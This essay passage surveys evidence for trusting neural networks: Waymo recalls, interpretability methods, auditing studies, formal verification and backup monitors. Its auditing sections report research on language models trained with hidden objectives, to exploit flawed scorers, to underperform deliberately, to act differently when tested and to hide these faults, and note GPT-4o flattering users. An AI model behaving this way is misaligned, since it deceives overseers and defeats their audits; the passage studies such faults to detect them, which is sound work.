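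Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July. According to its next recall notice, in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes two events that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy.

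These incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but they show copies of the same software failing together, in seven cars one night and three another, as one would expect when all the cars in a fleet have the same faults.

A second recall of the same 4,488 vehicles concerned officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. It had apparently recognised the signal but did not treat it as still in force, a mistake that a programmer writing every rule by hand could also have made.

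### Can anyone show that the school-bus fault has gone?

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 Waymos driving past such buses, one of them while a student was still in the road. Waymo told regulators that it had finished installing a fix on 17 November, and it filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a car slows but does not stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

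In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the fix, and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public and that opening an inquiry is not a finding.

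The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 12 school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, while the fleet doubled in size. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the number per mile fell by 70%. Outsiders can't tell whether something like this happened without the total, the dates and the mileage. Even a 70% fall would leave a defect that the recall was supposed to remove.

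The months without a citation are better evidence for Waymo. The company has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means at least 2,000, and schools were open for about 24 weeks between March and early November, the cars met roughly 48,000 buses or more. By the 3/p rule, no violations in 48,000 encounters would give 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one bus in 16,000. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. If only one violation in ten is caught, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about one bus in 1,600.

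Knowing the cause would allow a stronger conclusion. If, for example, a timer made the software discard its record of a stopped bus after ten seconds, engineers could correct it, show that every car now waits as long as the lights flash, and be fairly sure that the fault would not return. If the network instead misclassifies certain patterns of lights, they can retrain it on the patterns they have, but they can't be sure they have them all. Waymo apparently wasn't sure it had them all, since it worked with the Austin district after the recall to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

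At least one violation had a human cause. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so people make this mistake too, though their rate of violations per bus seems to be unknown.

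The public filings do not establish that the opacity of Waymo's networks caused any of these faults. The causes could lie in the networks, the hand-written software, the remote staff or the way they work together, and one aim of the new inquiry is to find out which. The case does show that counting violations can reveal whether a fault has become rarer, but cannot prove that it is gone. Waymo can count school-bus violations because they are common and mostly harmless, whereas the engineers who modified the Comet after its first break-up learned that they had missed the cause only when another crashed.

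### Cruise and Tesla

The evidence for Waymo does not apply to other driverless cars. Cruise, a General Motors company, ran a driverless service in San Francisco at the same time. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month, and General Motors later closed the service.

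Nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate for the whole period because the company did not publish the necessary mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early reports to California regulators and found more crashes per mile for Cruise than for Waymo, but from only about 750,000 Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles. Another rough comparison is possible for 2023, when the IIHS counted 38 crashes that a person might have reported for Cruise's driverless cars and 16 for Waymo's, which drove about nine million miles. To match Waymo's rate, Cruise would have had to drive about 22 million miles before it stopped in October, and it probably drove far fewer.

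The data on who caused the crashes are less informative. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes, and Waymo's in 10 of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tesla's newer robotaxi service in Austin is even harder to assess. By February 2026, it had 14 crashes in the federal database, according to *Waymo vs. Mensch*, an article in the German magazine auto motor und sport. Tesla often redacts the crash descriptions as confidential business information. Whether 14 crashes is a good record depends on how many miles the cars drove and how closely people supervised them.

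### How far the averages reach

There is good evidence that a Waymo ride across Phoenix on an ordinary day is less likely to injure someone than the same ride with an average driver. The evidence for a new city is indirect. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, but its crash comparison covers five, none of which gets much snow. The figures also pool every version of the software, so they can't show how safe the latest update is.

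The 271 million miles in the comparison were all driven off freeways, so they gave no evidence of how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Even on the roads that were included, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a situation arises once in ten million miles, and the car seriously injures someone in one of every ten such encounters. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, that situation would have arisen about 27 times and caused two or three serious crashes. The company has had three in total, so its record would look much as it does now.

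California's regulators banned Waymo's cars from freeways until the company could show that it had corrected the problem, but let them keep carrying passengers on other streets, where they were providing more than half a million rides a week.

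## What looking inside a network adds to testing

If a neural network makes a car drive past stopped school buses, its developers can retrain it and count how many the car still passes. If they could find the cause inside the network, they might learn much sooner whether the repair had worked. Interpretability researchers hope to provide that knowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, defining understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers divide the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then test the guess. Testing is the most important step for safety, because a false explanation can be as persuasive as a true one.

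### Highlighting parts of the input

The heat maps that doctors see on chest X-rays are saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. The simplest kind uses derivatives, as training does. If S is the network's score for a category and xᵢ is the value of one pixel, a program computes ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. It does this for every pixel and draws the large values as bright spots.

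*Trust in AI* mentions an analysis of influential features which found that an image network used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knew this could predict that the network would report sauce where there was only a spoon, and miss sauce served without one.

Critics say that such maps may have little to do with the network. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, cites a 2020 paper in which saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of a network to random values. The experiment appears to come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, whose results were more mixed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map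 that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change.

Maps made by a method called Guided Backpropagation, and by one that builds on it, stayed the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training. The simple map described above did change, as did one called GradCAM. With some other methods, the bird stayed visible but the marks showing which pixels counted for or against the answer were scrambled. The critics are therefore right about only some popular maps. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead its reader.

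### Training simple detectors on internal activity

A probe is a simple detector that researchers train on a network's internal activity without changing the network. They run the network on many examples and record the activity h of one layer for each. Then they look for weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when an example has some property and negative when it doesn't.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from a chatbot model's internal activity. They used about 4,000 examples, then tested the probe on 3,850 requests from other collections. Some were harmful requests wrapped in unfamiliar "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a chatbot to answer. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a nasty request in capital letters. The probe was nearly perfect on these too.

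The probe could easily have learned to detect formatting instead of harmfulness. In the original data, harmful and harmless requests differed in their formatting, including whether they ended in brackets, and the team had to remove these differences first. Even an accurate probe shows only that a layer contains some information, not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the layer's activity and see what happens to the output.

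In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern of network activity that separated honest answers from dishonest ones. They added this pattern to the activity of models with hidden faults to make the faults easier to expose. The altered models' output often included confessions to faults they didn't have.

### Breaking activity into features

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so naming the units one by one doesn't get far. The usual explanation is that a network can represent more concepts than it has units, because each concept corresponds to a pattern across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activity x of a layer as a sum,

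x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the z at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that make one z large, and give the feature a name.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in this way. When they artificially strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that they had named the feature correctly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

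Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many features the method misses. They built artificial activity from 3,200 known patterns, so they could check which ones were recovered. In the more realistic version, some patterns were common and others rare. Four leading sparse autoencoder designs all reproduced the activity fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns and the best recovered 43%. They mainly recovered the most common patterns and missed the rare ones. This is discouraging for safety, because ordinary testing is also weakest on rare cases.

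Nobody knows for certain which features a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions in which important parts were kept random or nearly random. On a test of how easily people or programs could describe the features, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On a test of making precise changes to the model, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the features are real.

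Even a partly random autoencoder could learn a good deal, so its features may still be meaningful. The mildest restriction let each feature move away from its random starting pattern until the similarity between them fell to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Such a feature can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real pattern, while two random patterns in a layer of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

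Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat existing methods at a useful job, detecting harmful requests. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

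Hendrycks and Hiscott count this result against mechanistic research, and it is a setback for sparse autoencoders. But the simple method that outperformed them was a probe, which also reads the network's internal activity. The autoencoders were also of some use because they revealed the brackets in the data, although the team thinks it could have found those by other means.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders do badly when researchers already know which concept they want, and better when they don't. Finding unknown concepts would still be valuable for safety, because nobody can train a probe for a fault they haven't thought of.

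### Tracing and altering circuits

A circuit is a group of features or units that work together in steps. In early image networks, researchers found units that responded to cars by relying on other units that responded to wheels, provided the wheels were underneath. Amodei gives a newer example, in which a language model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity for "Dallas" triggered activity for "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin".

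If that account is right, replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California should change the answer to Sacramento. Anthropic's researchers made this replacement, and the answer changed as predicted. This is a much better test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, because the prediction could have failed.

A circuit can explain how a model answers one kind of question but fail to explain how it answers a slightly different kind. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions. According to AI Frontiers, the parts they had identified did less well when they changed the format slightly, so other parts must have been involved. People who rely on an explanation like this need to know the conditions under which it holds.

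### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test whether inspection finds faults by planting some and asking others to look for them. In a 2025 exercise, one team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. Four other teams investigated, and three found the hidden objective. Amodei writes that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. The exercise therefore doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model rather than from reading its training data.

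Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger and cleaner comparison. They trained 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests or writing programs that only appear to solve a problem. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the guesses was right.

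The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Instead of chatting, it had the model continue raw text from many different openings supplied by a second model. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The tools that inspected or altered internal activity helped on the easiest models, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation. They made little difference on others, and slightly worsened results on the models trained most strongly against confession.

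Inspection helped most with a model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias through conversation in only one of 16 investigations. With sparse autoencoders it found the bias in eight, because features related to government and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, it succeeded in 14. Two tools that used only the model's outputs reached 15. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders helped little, which makes it less likely that they are good at finding unknown faults.

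These results may understate how much inspection can help. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good clues. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder had found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have done better, just as the results of the mammography trials depended partly on the radiologists who used the software.

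In other ways the exercise was too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises naturally may be more spread out. Someone investigating a real system would also not know which of ten guesses was right, or whether there was any fault to find. The raw-text tool succeeded partly because of how the faults were planted, since it worked best on models trained on documents that described the models' faults. On the hardest models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

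Testing from outside can also miss flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers reversed the effect of one symptom or characteristic in models that predict patient outcomes, and a language model then looked for the flaw using only queries. It found a reversed effect of unconsciousness in all three attempts because the reversal greatly changed the predictions, though for only 1% of patients. It missed another reversed effect in all three attempts, one that changed the predictions for 18% of patients but by a smaller amount.

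That flaw was in a logistic regression, so a doctor could have read the weights, much as Rudin would recommend, and noticed that one had the wrong sign. An automatic audit script also detected the flaw.

None of these exercises involved a dangerous fault that had arisen by itself and survived thorough testing. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk comes closer, but Caruana's team found that fault by reading a simpler model. In the spoon example, failures were predicted from an explanation, but no lives depended on the result.

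### What the researchers expect

Amodei thinks interpretability work is urgent. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and expects one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He fears that extremely powerful systems may arrive before such a scan is ready, and considers it unacceptable for people not to know how those systems work. He calls this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but that is doubtful, since people made steel and used anaesthetics long before they understood how either worked.

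His argument is more convincing about deception. If a model has learned to deceive people, its answers are poor evidence of whether it is doing so, and more conversation may not help. Even imperfect evidence from inside the model would then be very valuable. But this argument gives little reason to look inside a pedestrian detector, which has no comparable way to hide its mistakes from a tester who shows it the right picture.

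Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott expect little from attempts to explain a network through its units and circuits. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking each molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could capture the behaviour of a model whose weights can fill terabytes. Any summary short enough to grasp would leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

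This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a network does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one fault, such as "uses spoons to recognise sauce". Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust patterns across many units, an approach called representation engineering, which they say has made models more honest and harder to attack. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, one such pattern was among the more useful internal tools, but the honesty pattern reduced the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%. Researchers who work at this higher level therefore still need to check what a pattern actually does.

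Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, takes a middle position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He thinks it is foolish to dismiss the field outright, and notes that biologists keep studying systems far less accessible than a neural network. But he admits that he cannot point to a real success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without tracing circuits inside the model.

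If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would pay for large teams of people and AI systems to attack it, and would rely on their findings in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. This combination seems to best fit the evidence from planted faults, where clever questioning usually worked better than inspecting the network but still missed many faults.

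### Whether free access to a black box is enough

In *Trust in AI*, Max Shen makes a stronger claim than Potts does. He argues that being able to run a network at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. He reasons that trusting a network means predicting how well it will do a stated job. Because a network is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, a person who can run it on any data and any task can measure whatever they need to know.

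It seems right that trusting a pedestrian detector means being able to predict how well it will do its job, but for some other systems the job is hard to state. Shen acknowledges that nobody has a good way to compute whether a system adheres to moral principles, but he would rather people work on better definitions than turn to interpretability.

A network with frozen weights is also a fixed function, if any random numbers it uses count as part of the input. But this guarantees the same behaviour only for identical inputs. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its test inputs must differ from those in real use. Updating the model also creates a new function.

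A larger problem with the claim that running the network is sufficient is that testers can't try every input. If each of the three million numbers in a one-megapixel colour picture has 256 possible values, the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits. Testers therefore have to take samples. *Trust in AI* distinguishes testers who have plenty of independent samples from real use, and can estimate the network's performance directly, from those who don't and have to infer it from other evidence. Unlimited access to a detector doesn't give testers pictures of next winter's streets or the correct labels.

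Shen acknowledges that free access is sufficient "in principle" but that the effort can be enormous in practice. His conclusion that interpretability is unnecessary depends on that sufficiency, so it holds only for testers with enough time and the right samples. Other testers may need to know something about what the network relies on before they can say how it will behave in a new setting.

Shen has a stronger case when he says that looking inside isn't sufficient. Programmers run their code even after reading it carefully, and researchers test drugs however good the theory behind them. Shen limits this claim to "many real problems", since someone may be able to judge a very simple model by reading it. Anyone who can inspect a network can nearly always run it too, so the choice in practice is between testing alone and testing with some inspection. Shen grants that inspection can reduce the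 amount of data testers need.

### What partial understanding could contribute

That saving can be large. Suppose the detector that relies on moving legs misses half of all wheelchair users, and they make up one in 10,000 of the people it encounters. This flaw then makes it miss one person in 20,000. Testers who choose encounters at random need about 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such miss. If engineers have found signs inside the network that it relies on legs, they can test it on pictures of wheelchair users, and five independent pictures give a 97% chance of at least one miss.

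An explanation used in this way doesn't have to be complete, or even very reliable, because a wrong one wastes only five test pictures. Shipyards in 1943 likewise needed a hint about what to test more than they needed dislocation theory.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could help developers repair the causes of known failures, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers and anticipate failures that no test has yet produced. Repair is probably the easiest of these to check, because developers already have examples of the failure and can see whether it stops. They would still need to test new examples, in case the repair works only on the ones they already had.

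Probes may be useful sooner. Smith and colleagues expect them to monitor current models for unsafe behaviour with little computation. A probe could run alongside a network and raise an alarm when the network's internal activity resembled its activity in earlier failures. This would not require an explanation of the whole network, and testers could count the probe's false alarms and misses as they count the network's own mistakes.

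Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to improve tests. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a language model to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation. They could then make it behave during tests as it would in ordinary use by adding a pattern to its internal activity. If this works on models that learn to tell tests from ordinary use without being deliberately trained to, it would help testers in cases where asking more questions alone might not.

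Using inspection to declare a network free of faults is much harder. Suppose that, before an audit, engineers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. Suppose also that the audit finds 58% of such faults, the rate of the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

0.1 × 0.42 ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

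On their hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a clean audit at that rate would leave the chance at about 8%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of whether understanding models makes them safer, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. An engineer who treated a clean audit as proof of safety would have that false confidence, and might cut back the tests that could have found a fault the audit missed.

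## Proofs, backup systems and what certifiers accept

A mathematical proof can rule out a fault that an audit might miss, because it covers every input in a chosen range, including inputs that nobody has tried. The engineer who asks for the proof doesn't need to know what any part of the network does. The hard part is often finding a requirement that is precise enough to prove and worth proving.

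### Proving a requirement for every input

Suppose a tiny network has two units and one input, x, which always lies between −1 and 1. The first unit outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network's output, y, is their sum. An engineer needs y to stay below 1.5. She could test a thousand values of x without a failure and still not know whether y stays below 1.5 for the values in between.

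A program called a verifier can prove that y never reaches 1.5. It first calculates that each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2. This rough limit doesn't rule out 1.5, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible x, so y never exceeds 1.

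Each extra unit can double the number of cases. For 300 units that makes up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, so a verifier is practical only if it can skip almost all of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) managed this for 45 networks of 300 units each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had trained the networks to replace the original design's two-gigabyte lookup table, using less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

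The verifier Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the allowed range that makes the network's output break the requirement. Any such input is a real failure, and if Reluplex proves that none exists, the requirement holds for the whole range. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can handle everything in this search except the points where units cut off at zero. Reluplex ignores the cut-offs at first, then repairs those that its tentative solution violates. It splits a unit into two cases, cut off or not, only after several repairs have failed. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the units, the limits it had worked out on the units' values settled which case applied to the rest.

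| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft approaching head-on at close range: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Slower aircraft close ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
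| Four requirements for particular near or distant encounters | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the fourth row were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the engineers decided this was acceptable, so the error was in the requirement.

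A proof also covers only the range of inputs that somebody chose. In the first row, the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and the two are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network won't announce "clear of conflict" at that moment, but the advice would come too late to help. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid collisions.

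Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and researchers compare them every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 networks ranged from about a hundred weights to 138 million, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network, but the tools may not have solved the problems with the largest networks. Difficulty also depends on the question, since checking tiny changes to one picture can be easier than checking every possible encounter between two aircraft.

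Verifiers can make mistakes too. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Computers round numbers, while many proofs assume exact arithmetic, and under the old rules two contradictory answers could both have counted as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026 for these reasons. An AI system wrote the tool that came second, vibecheck, for its developers over two months. Relying on its proofs in an aircraft would require a simpler, separate program to check them.

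### "This is a pedestrian" has no formula

Katz and colleagues could state their requirements because distance, angle and speed are numbers with a plain meaning. Nobody can turn "find every pedestrian" into a rule about pixels, so no verifier can prove that a detector does it.

Researchers usually prove the weaker claim that the network gives the same answer for every picture in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount ε from one picture that a person has labelled. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples within that range, which no number of attempted attacks could do. But if a pedestrian in the picture takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies.

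One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a network that generates camera pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle. A second network judges the pictures, and the verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. The verifier can then prove a property for every picture the generator can produce over a range of distances, which is closer to what a driver cares about than a proof about small changes to pixels. However, the proof applies to real streets only to the extent that the generated pictures resemble them, and engineers can check the resemblance only by testing.

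### Limiting the harm when a network is wrong

Some engineers accept that a network will sometimes be wrong, so they add a simpler program, called a monitor, to keep it within set limits. In a self-driving car, the monitor checks each of the network's decisions and switches to a basic backup, such as braking, before the car reaches a state from which it can't recover.

A monitor for a car could use a laser scanner, which measures the distance d to the nearest object ahead. By the braking equation, the car can stop in time only if

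v ≤ √(2μgd).

With an object 30 metres away and a friction μ of 0.7, the limit is about 73 km/h, ignoring the short delay before the brakes act. If the network chooses a higher speed, the monitor brakes. An engineer can read a program like this in a few minutes, and a verifier can check it for every speed and distance. The monitor brakes for anything solid, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it does need the right value of μ. On ice, with μ at 0.1, the safe speed is 28 km/h, and a monitor set for dry asphalt would still allow 73 km/h.

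Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses it along with other techniques and concludes that certification still needs significant advances before safety-critical systems can rely on machine learning.

### Two channels that fail together

Suppose a network and its backup each fail once in a thousand uses. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same use with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Testers would need three million uses without a failure to demonstrate that figure for the whole system. If they could assume independence, they would only need to show that the network and the backup each fail no more than once in a thousand uses, which takes about 3,000 failure-free uses of each.

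Now suppose that each channel fails only on snowy nights, which make up 1% of uses, and that it fails in 10% of those uses. Each still fails once in a thousand uses overall. But both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all uses, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate in the first calculation. This is true even though, on a snowy night, one channel's failure makes the other's no more likely. If the two always fail on exactly the same occasions, they fail together once in a thousand uses, and the backup does not reduce the failure rate at all.

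Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect mathematically in 1985. If a and b are the probabilities that the two channels fail in a particular kind of situation, then over all situations

P(both fail) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when both channels tend to fail in the same situations. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that it can also be negative, if the backup does best where the main channel does worst. Two such channels would fail together less often than independent ones. Radar works as well at night as by day, so it is a better backup for a camera than a second camera would be.

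John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and all the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight did on a few of these. Independent failures would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Several students had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the geometry, such as what to do when three points lie in a line.

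Supporters of the method objected that professional programmers following a stricter process might have done better. That may be true, but it needs evidence. Most failures in the experiment affected only one program, so a second version would often have helped, though less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. The altered pictures that fooled two networks at once show that neural networks can share errors too.

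### A backup that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. In a 2012 paper they considered a complex channel paired with one so simple that it may have no faults. A channel without faults never fails, whatever situation arises. Whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before the system is switched on, so it doesn't depend on which uses turn out to be difficult. If the complex channel fails with probability p, and the simple one has a probability q of containing any fault, then

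P(both fail) ≤ p × q.

This already pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup fails every time the main channel does. With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, the pair fails on at most one use in 100,000. Testers can measure p even for a network that nobody understands. They would estimate q from the backup's small size, careful review and formal proof.

The people who estimate p and q may be wrong about both for the same reason, such as a mistaken requirement that both channels follow. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that such a mistake defeats the whole system, which changes the limit to C + (1 − C)pq. If C is one in 10,000, the system may fail once in about 9,000 uses, and nearly all of that risk comes from C. Engineers would then reduce the risk more by looking for the shared mistake than by improving the network further.

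Littlewood and Rushby's argument depends on a backup that somebody could reasonably believe to be faultless, so a short program suits it better than a second neural network. They also count the harm a backup does by acting when it shouldn't. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a motorway may cause a crash, and fear of such false alarms leads engineers to weaken their backups.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking because it might have interfered with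 their own system. The only remaining backup was the human safety driver, who was looking away from the road.

Some jobs have no simple backup. A laser scanner can detect a school bus in the way, but not its flashing red lights. Nobody can write a short program that finds tumours in a mammogram, so the backup for a network there is usually a radiologist, whose mistakes may overlap with the network's. In other jobs, the backup has no safe action to switch to. A slow shuttle can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops in the fast lane is in danger, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

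### Why certifiers can't trace a weight

Aviation software standards expect developers to trace every requirement down to the code that fulfils it. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers turn this into more detailed requirements for the altitude signal, the wheel sensors and the alarm, and programmers write code for each. Reviewers then check that every requirement has been implemented and that every line of code serves a requirement. Developers have to justify or remove any line that doesn't.

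Reviewers can trace a neural network's arithmetic code to requirements, but not its weights, because no requirement specifies that a certain weight should be 0.37. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between a system's requirements and its implementation as "broken" when the implementation is learned. It adds that engineers may be unable to list the ways a network could fail, which makes the usual failure analysis difficult.

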